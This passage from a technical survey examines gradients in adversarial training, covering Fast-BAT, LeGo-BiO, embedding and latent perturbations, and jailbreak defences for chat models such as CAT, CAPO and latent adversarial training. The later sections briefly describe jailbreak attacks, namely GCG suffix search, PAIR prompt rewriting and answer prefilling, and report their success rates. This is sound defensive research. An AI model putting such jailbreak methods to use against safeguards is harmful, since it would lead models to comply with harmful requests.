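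Fiez and colleagues drew more modest conclusions from these experiments over time. In the 2021 preprint, they described differentiating through the adversary as key to both robustness and fast convergence. In the version published a year later, they claimed faster convergence, called the results a proof of concept and said that more work was needed on larger benchmarks.

### A one-step attack with an implicit gradient

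Fast-BAT, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in their paper on bilevel optimisation, works at the scale of CIFAR-10. It replaces the loss in the attack's problem with a straight-line approximation around a starting point z and adds a quadratic penalty:

maximise over δ in S: (δ − z)ᵀg(z) − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖²

where g(z) is the input gradient at z. The exact solution is a single plain gradient step of size 1/λ, followed by clipping:

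δ = clip( z + g(z)/λ )

Replacing g(z) with its sign turns this into FGSM started from z, and the response term becomes zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret fast sign-based training as approximately solving this simplified bilevel problem rather than the original min-max problem. Fast-BAT uses the gradient without taking its sign, so it has a response term to compute.

They derive it by implicit differentiation, using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend "the gradient is zero" to problems with limits. Colour values at their limits have no response, and for the others the mixed second derivatives divided by λ give the response. The update is

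θ ← θ − α₁ ∂L/∂θ − (α₂/λ) (∂²L/∂δ∂θ)ᵀ C ∂L/∂δ

Here C is the diagonal matrix from before, with a 0 for each clipped value and a 1 for each free one, and α₁ and α₂ are separate learning rates. All derivatives are evaluated at the perturbation the attack returned.

Zhang and colleagues object to unrolling here because the chain rule isn't valid at the kinks in clipping. But for a single step, the two approaches are nearly the same. Differentiating the clipped step directly gives the same formula for every colour value that isn't exactly at the edge of clipping, except that the mixed derivatives are evaluated at z. In the version that performed best, z comes from an earlier unsigned gradient step, so it also depends on θ, and the formula ignores that dependence.

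### How much of the response term does Fast-BAT use?

If the learning rates α₁ and α₂ were equal, the update would follow the total gradient of the one-step attack, up to these approximations. Zhang and colleagues instead set α₂/λ to 0.1α₁. At ε = 8/255 they use λ = 255/5000, or about 0.05, so α₂ is about 0.005α₁. The update therefore includes the response term at about 0.5% of its full weight, compared with about 1% at ε = 16/255.

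When the attack maximises the training loss, this extra term has a simple interpretation. With the perturbation and C held fixed, (∂²L/∂δ∂θ)ᵀ C ∂L/∂δ is the gradient in θ of ½‖C ∂L/∂δ‖². So every Fast-BAT update is an ordinary partial-gradient step on the loss

L + 0.05 ‖C ∂L/∂δ‖²

Fast-BAT is adversarial training with a small penalty on the length of the input gradient at the perturbed image, where the length counts only the colour values that can still change.

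Zhang and colleagues describe the method as free of explicit regularisation, but report that input gradients at nearby points stay almost as well aligned as under GradAlign. The hidden penalty may be part of the reason, since it also limits how much the network responds to small changes in the input.

### Results for Fast-BAT

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 ten times, for 20 passes each, and averaged the results of the most robust checkpoint from each run. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, with the same ε in training and testing.

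| Training method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 82.4 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 12.5 |
| GradAlign | 79.7 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 18.0 |
| Two-step PGD | 82.0 | 41.7 | 68.0 | 15.4 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 18.8 |

Fast-BAT was the most robust method at both sizes. Its gains at ε = 8/255 are many times larger than the variation between runs, and weak test attacks are unlikely to explain them because AutoAttack is independent of the training attack. Perturbations transferred from ordinary networks did far less damage than direct attacks, which also suggests that the robustness is real, because the reverse is often true of a network that merely hides its gradients.

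The pattern also held for two larger networks. Fast-BAT's accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255 was 49.2% on a 50-layer residual network and 49.9% on a wide residual network, compared with 46.2% and 45.5% for training with two-step PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was four to five points lower than with two-step PGD on both networks. On CIFAR-10, Fast-BAT avoided catastrophic overfitting at the larger values of ε where FGSM training collapsed.

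But the methods compared didn't use the same amount of computation. One pass took 61 seconds with Fast-BAT and 23 with FGSM. An FGSM update needs one gradient computation for the attack and one for the parameters, so in 61 seconds there would be time for roughly four attack steps and an update. Two-step PGD is closer to Fast-BAT in computation than FGSM is, but it still computes fewer derivatives than Fast-BAT. GradAlign, at 75 seconds, was the only slower method in the table.

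The attacks also differ, since Fast-BAT takes unsigned steps from an unsigned warm-up while the other methods in the table take signed steps. Isolating the response term requires keeping Fast-BAT's attack and varying only α₂. Zhang and colleagues report that a proper choice of α₂ helps prevent catastrophic overfitting, so the extra term does seem to contribute. But because its weight is so low, this result is better evidence for a light gradient penalty than for training on the total gradient.

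Another ablation tested a more exact implicit gradient. Fast-BAT assumes that the loss has no curvature in δ apart from the penalty, which is roughly true of ReLU networks. Including the curvature raised accuracy under PGD from 48.8% to 49.1% at ε = 8/255 and from 27.7% to 27.8% at 16/255. Accuracy on clean images fell by about a third of a point, and a pass took 83 seconds. The more exact derivative therefore made little difference, as expected if the implicit gradient term acts mainly as a mild penalty.

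Zhang and colleagues also prove that Fast-BAT approaches a stationary point, or a small neighbourhood of one, at a rate of 1/√T. The proof assumes limits on the bias of the gradient estimates. Also, a stationary point of the simplified problem is not necessarily a stationary point of the robust loss.

### Unrolling for language tasks

Zuo and colleagues (2021) unrolled the attack for language models in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method uses the chain rule to differentiate through several steps of projected gradient ascent. It was meant to improve generalisation, meaning performance on new, unattacked text.

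Such a gain is weak evidence about the robust loss. A perturbation far from the worst one can still improve generalisation by acting as a regulariser, and the calculation for small steps suggests that the total gradient can improve it by smoothing the model. The experiment therefore tests something different from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparisons.

### Finite differences with eleven million parameters

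*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) considers a defender who sees the perturbations but knows neither the attacker's loss nor its algorithm, so the defender cannot use unrolling or implicit differentiation. Its method, LeGo-BiO, treats the returned perturbation as data, as standard adversarial training does, and uses finite differences to estimate how the perturbation responds to changes in the model.

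For parameter j, the method takes the parameters from before the latest update and changes only the j-th one, to its new value. It queries the attack at this point, subtracts the two perturbations and divides by the change sⱼ. The response term for that parameter is the inner product

( [δ(θ) − δ(θ with parameter j changed)] / sⱼ )ᵀ ∂L/∂δ

up to the sign convention for sⱼ. The loss itself is available to the defender, so ∂L/∂θ and ∂L/∂δ come from ordinary backward passes. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is less noisy than estimating the whole derivative from differences in the loss.

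They prove convergence at a rate of 1/T with exact gradients and 1/√T with random batches, provided the attack's error shrinks geometrically during training. If the error stays constant, the squared gradient settles at a level proportional to the number of parameters times the squared error. The proof also requires the derivative of the attack's output to change at a bounded rate, a condition that clipping and signed steps violate.

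A full sweep over the parameters takes one attack per parameter, plus one for the comparison point. The CIFAR-10 experiment used an 18-layer residual network with 11,172,170 parameters, so a sweep would take more than eleven million attacks on every batch. If each attack took a hundredth of a second, one update would take 31 hours, and a pass through the data requires 391 updates.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that full sweeps suit problems with a moderate number of parameters. For large networks, they suggest querying a small random selection of parameters or working with blocks and layers, and they leave analyzing these variants to future work. Their description of the CIFAR-10 set-up gives the size of the network but not how many parameters they queried per update. This number matters because every parameter without a query receives only its partial gradient. If the queries covered a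 thousand parameters, more than 99.99% of the update would be ordinary adversarial training.

They trained and tested at ε = 10/255. The robust accuracy in the table is for 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.2 | 39.1 | cyclic, up to 2.0 |
| Fast-BAT | 76.0 | 39.8 | constant, 0.05 |
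| FGSM from a random start | 73.3 | 32.6 | constant, 0.1 |
| GradAlign | 71.4 | 36.4 | constant, 0.05 |

The table doesn't establish Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that LeGo-BiO approximates the total gradient about as well as methods that can differentiate the attack. Fast-BAT follows only a small fraction of the response term, so matching its accuracy isn't evidence of an accurate total gradient.

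The learning rates may also have caused some of the differences. LeGo-BiO used a cyclic schedule, while the other three methods used constant rates, which may partly explain its 6.5-point advantage over FGSM training. Zhang and colleagues used a cyclic schedule for all the methods in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

The training attack may also differ, since LeGo-BiO obtained its perturbations from PGD, whereas FGSM and GradAlign train with single-step attacks. The comparison lacks the most relevant baseline, ordinary adversarial training with the same PGD attack and cyclic schedule but no response term. It also lacks a test with AutoAttack.

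## Does the shortcut still hold for perturbations of embeddings, activations or text?

Most of the experiments so far perturbed images and used the same allowed set S for every model. Danskin's theorem requires that S not depend on θ, and this condition is harder to meet with language models. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so researchers usually perturb embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to words or parts of words) or activations (the vectors one layer passes to the next). Training changes both, so a bound tied to their size makes S depend on θ.

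### A radius that depends on the model

Consider the loss

L(θ, δ) = ½(θ − 1)² + δ, with |δ| at most 0.3θ and θ at least 0

The worst perturbation is δ = 0.3θ, so the robust loss is ½(θ − 1)² + 0.3θ. Its slope is θ − 0.7, so it reaches its minimum of 0.255 at θ = 0.7. If the update holds δ fixed, it uses the slope θ − 1 instead, and training ends at θ = 1, where the robust loss is 0.300. The attack is exact, so running it longer wouldn't help. The 0.3 missing from the slope is the rate at which the bound grows with θ.

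The remedy is to hold u fixed instead of δ, where δ = 0.3θu and u is between −1 and 1. The set of allowed u doesn't depend on θ, so the theorem applies to the loss ½(θ − 1)² + 0.3θu. The maximiser is u = 1, and holding it fixed gives the correct slope, θ − 1 + 0.3.

The same substitution works for any ball whose radius r(θ) depends on the model. With δ = r(θ)u, the gradient with u held fixed is

∂L/∂θ + (uᵀ ∂L/∂δ) ∇r(θ)

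In code, one divides the perturbation δ by the radius r, detaches the result u, and multiplies it by a newly computed r that stays in the graph. The second term remains even with signed steps. If the bound and the step size both scale with r, small changes in θ leave u constant but still change δ through r.

The centre of the set can depend on θ too. Suppose an attack searches for a perturbed activation z within a fixed distance of the clean activation h(θ). Holding z fixed cuts off the gradient to all the layers that computed h. Writing z = h(θ) + δ, holding δ fixed and letting the gradient flow through h gives the correct gradient. Code that detaches the whole perturbed input is correct for images, because the clean image doesn't depend on θ, but it is wrong for activations.

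### A fixed radius in a space that training can stretch

If the radius is constant, the theorem applies, but training can also lower the robust loss by enlarging the embeddings. In a classifier with a single word whose embedding is the number e, the margin is w(e + δ), with |δ| at most 0.3. At e = w = 1, the worst margin is 0.7. At e = 10 and w = 0.1, the clean margin is still 1 but the worst margin is 0.97. The gradient is correct, because the robust loss has fallen. But the distances between words grow along with the embeddings, so an attacker who swaps real words is as strong as before.

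Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, anticipated this and, to prevent it, normalised the embeddings before perturbing them. They subtracted the mean embedding and divided by the standard deviation, weighting both by word frequency. Enlarging every embedding by the same factor then has no effect.

Miyato and colleagues' attack takes one step of length ε along the normalised gradient. They compute it from a constant copy of the parameters and say that gradients should not flow through its construction. A normalised step generally has a non-zero response term, which this convention omits. A second version needs no labels and penalises the divergence between the predictions on clean and perturbed text. Its formula also holds the clean prediction constant, which goes further than Danskin's theorem allows, as the discussion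 of TRADES explained. It still cut the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. But Miyato and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary text and did not present the method as a defence.

Another way to discourage stretching is to make the radius proportional to the embedding. In the one-word example, let |δ| be at most 0.3e. The worst margin is then 0.7we, which stretching doesn't change. At e = w = 1, its derivatives are 0.7 in e and 0.7 in w. Holding δ fixed at −0.3 instead gives 1 and 0.7, the same as for a constant radius of 0.3. The update therefore still favours larger embeddings, although stretching no longer helps. Writing δ = 0.3eu and holding u = −1 fixed gives the correct derivatives.

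*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer with a trainable embedding matrix. Its bound on the damage from input attacks shrinks as the embedding-space radius used in training grows. The bound is also smaller for embedding matrices whose singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs, are neither too large nor too small. The need to avoid large singular values fits the concern about stretching, though the proof covers only linear transformers.

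### Embedding attacks on chat models

More recent work uses embedding perturbations to defend chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let the attack move the embedding of each token in a harmful prompt by up to ε in Euclidean length. The attack runs for ten steps to maximize the probability of a particular harmful answer.

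The CAT method then updates the model on the perturbed prompt with two terms, one that raises the probability of a refusal and one that lowers the probability of the harmful answer. A third term, which involves no perturbation, preserves the model's performance on ordinary requests.

The attack maximises only the probability of the harmful answer, so CAT can fail the test for mismatched losses. Suppose one perturbation gives the refusal and the harmful answer a probability of 0.4 each, and another gives the refusal 0.01 and the harmful answer 0.1. The attack selects the first. But the two training terms add up to 0 at the first perturbation and 2.3 at the second, because the second makes the refusal much less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues suggested computing a separate attack for each term, but did not try it because of the extra computation. Each term would then have its own maximiser,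 and the theorem would justify holding both perturbations fixed.

Their second method, CAPO, has a further mismatch. Let h be the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer, measured relative to the original model on the clean prompt. The training loss is the squared distance between h and a target, which is 2 in their setting. If h is above 2, a perturbation that lowers it slightly reduces the training loss.

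The response term is probably zero in both methods anyway. Their attack formula uses signed steps, and rescaling the result to a fixed length doesn't make it depend on θ. They set ε relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, but they train only small matrices added to the linear layers, so the embeddings and therefore ε should stay constant. Their count of forward and backward passes also includes none for differentiating through the attack.

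The mismatch didn't prevent large gains. On 40 harmful requests, CAT cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a harmful suffix by swapping tokens, from 70% to 5% on a Gemma model and from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral-7B. Against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, CAT cut the success rate on Mistral only from 90% to 77.5%. Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but no attack gave almost no protection against GCG, so the perturbations matter.

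Even if the gradient is correct, robustness in embedding space may not carry over to text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding and text attacks, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which builds on CAT and CAPO by adding a second maximisation, over the weights given to the adversarial examples. It chooses the worst weighting within a fixed distance of the training data's own distribution, which gives harder examples more weight. The set of allowed weightings doesn't depend on θ, so the update can hold the example weights fixed if they are the exact and only maximiser. Reweighting the examples doesn't correct a mismatch in the attack itself.

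### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead perturb activations in the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to. They usually do this at four layers spread through the network. The perturbation at each layer has its own limit on Euclidean length and changes only the prompt token positions. For every batch, PGD first finds the perturbations by minimising an attack loss, and the update then trains the model against them. The paper describes these as two separate stages, with no derivative through the first.

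They combined this with several existing training methods, each with its own pair of losses. The last column of the table shows the result of the mismatch test.

| Version | Aim of the attack | Aim of training under attack | Same worst perturbation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Harmful answer likely, refusal unlikely | Refusal likely, harmful answer unlikely | Not always |
| Preference training (DPO) | Prefer the harmful answer | Prefer the harmless answer | Yes |
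| Unlearning by gradient ascent | Text to be forgotten likely | The same text unlikely | For a single token, yes |
| Unlearning by misdirection (RMU) | Text to be forgotten likely | Activations close to a fixed random vector | No general reason |

In refusal training, the attack minimizes the training loss with the two answers swapped, which doesn't always maximize the training loss itself. With the probabilities from the CAT example, the attack's loss is 1.43 at the first perturbation and 2.31 at the second, so the attack again picks the first, even though the training loss is higher at the second (4.71, against 1.43 at the first). If the model could give only those two answers, the perturbation that minimized the attack's loss would always maximize the training loss.

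In the preference version, the training and attack losses always agree. Let z measure how strongly the perturbed model prefers the harmless answer, relative to a frozen reference model. Training minimises log(1 + e^(−z)), and the attack maximises −log(1 + e^z). Mianjy and Arora used this pair of losses for images, and it passes the test here for the same reason.

The misdirection version is at the other extreme, because the attack raises the probability of some text while training reduces a distance between activations. The response term can therefore be nonzero even when the attack is exact.

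The bounds are constants, so the stretching problem can also arise here. For some models, Sheshadri and colleagues penalise changes in the output on harmless prompts, but activations can still grow inside the network. They also tried limiting the perturbation in a rescaled space where activations vary equally in all directions. S is fixed if the rescaling is computed only once. If the rescaling changes with the model during training, the update should hold the rescaled perturbation fixed and differentiate through the rescaling.

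Their jailbreak tests on Llama-3-8B combined latent and embedding perturbations. PAIR's success rate fell from 14.3% with refusal training alone to 3.3%, and GCG's fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Training with an attack that only makes the refusal less likely gave much weaker protection against GCG and against attacks that write the start of the model's answer. So the aim of the attack matters in practice. We can't tell from these experiments whether the derivative also matters, because none of them trains the same model with and without the response term.

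### The closest thing to a test

SALT, the unrolled method for language tasks, includes the response term. Zuo and colleagues perturb embeddings to maximise the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, and training penalises the same divergence. The attack takes unsigned steps, and one or two were enough.

The main comparison is between SALT and SMART, an earlier method that uses a similar penalty but holds the perturbation fixed. SALT averaged 84.5 on the development set of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 83.8 for SMART. In English–Vietnamese translation, SALT scored 32.8 BLEU and SMART scored 31.5. On questions that people had written to fool language models, SALT's accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 47.8% for SMART.

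SMART also includes a second technique that limits how far each update moves the model, and its GLUE scores come from its own paper, so the difference isn't due to the response term alone. The question set comes closest to measuring robustness, but nobody searched for inputs that fool these models. The most suggestive result is that in German–English translation, SMART got steadily worse as the perturbation size ε rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while SALT hardly changed. The response term may explain this, since it favours parameters that weaken the attack, which can help on clean text without making the model more robust.

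### When the attack returns a string

An attack on text chooses from a finite list of strings. The list can be enormous (a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10⁹⁰ choices), but Danskin's theorem still applies because the list is finite. If one string is strictly the worst at θ, it remains the worst for all parameters close enough to θ, so the partial gradient on that string is the gradient of the robust loss.

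With text, there is no ordinary response derivative to add, because as θ changes, the search returns the same string for a while and then switches to another. An exact search switches only when two strings tie, so the attained loss has a kink there. A search that misses the worst string can switch at any point, and the loss can then jump, as it does with signed steps.

Some methods make the attack's search space continuous again by letting it blend synonyms. Raina and colleagues describe two, ASCC and DNE, which search the convex hull of the embeddings of a word's synonyms. If training also changes the embeddings, the hull changes with θ. The remedy for a changing radius also works here. The blend weights are always non-negative numbers that add up to one, whatever θ is, so the update can hold them fixed and let gradients flow into the embeddings.

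### Reusing old strings

Searching for strings takes so much computation that some methods reuse them. R2D2, a defence that trains chat models on suffixes from GCG, needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each new attack, compared with 10 of each for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues note that R2D2 therefore refreshes its strings only once every several updates. In between, the model trains on strings optimised against older parameters. The derivative of these strings with respect to the current parameters is exactly zero, so the only error is that the strings are out of date.

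The interior quadratic example, with slope θ − 1 + δ and worst perturbation δ = θ, shows the effect of reusing a stored perturbation. Suppose θ starts at 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the attack runs before every update, θ reaches 0.53 after ten updates, close to the optimum at 0.5. If it runs only once every ten updates, θ overshoots to 0.41, returns to 0.53 after ten more, and still converges. With a refresh every 50 updates, θ swings between about 0.2 and 0.8 for a long time. In this example, reuse doesn't change the value θ converges to, because the stored perturbation is no longer out of date once θ stops moving. With text, the model may also learn to resist little beyond the stored strings.

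According to Raina and colleagues, the most common method for text classifiers is to attack an ordinary model once and add the resulting strings to the training data, without ever refreshing them. They tested this on film reviews with DeepWordBug, which changes characters. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but under three attacks that replace words it rose by only 3 to 6 points.

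### When the attacker is a trained model

An attacker can also be a network, with parameters ω, that learns to produce perturbations or prompts. Training usually alternates between updating ω with the model fixed and updating θ with the attacker fixed. Danskin's theorem covers this with ω in place of δ, provided that the attacker's objective is the training loss and ω maximises it for the current model. After a few updates, the attacker is rarely optimal, which introduces an error like the one from reused strings.

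If the attacker's input includes something the model computes, such as its activations or gradients, the update must still backpropagate through that input, as in the reinforcement-learning paper discussed earlier.

A trained attacker that writes text also reintroduces a response derivative, which a search for strings doesn't have. Each string is discrete, but the probability of writing it changes smoothly with the attacker's parameters ω. If small changes in θ lead to small changes in the trained ω, the average loss over the attacker's strings changes smoothly too. Estimating this effect would require differentiating through the attacker's training.

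Researchers have tried something similar with generative adversarial networks, by differentiating through several updates of the discriminator. Zuo and colleagues cite later studies where this did not reliably improve training. They blame the discriminator's many parameters, which they say make the gradients noisy. They argue that the method works better for perturbations of embeddings because these have far fewer dimensions. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of holding the attacker fixed when one language model is trained against another.
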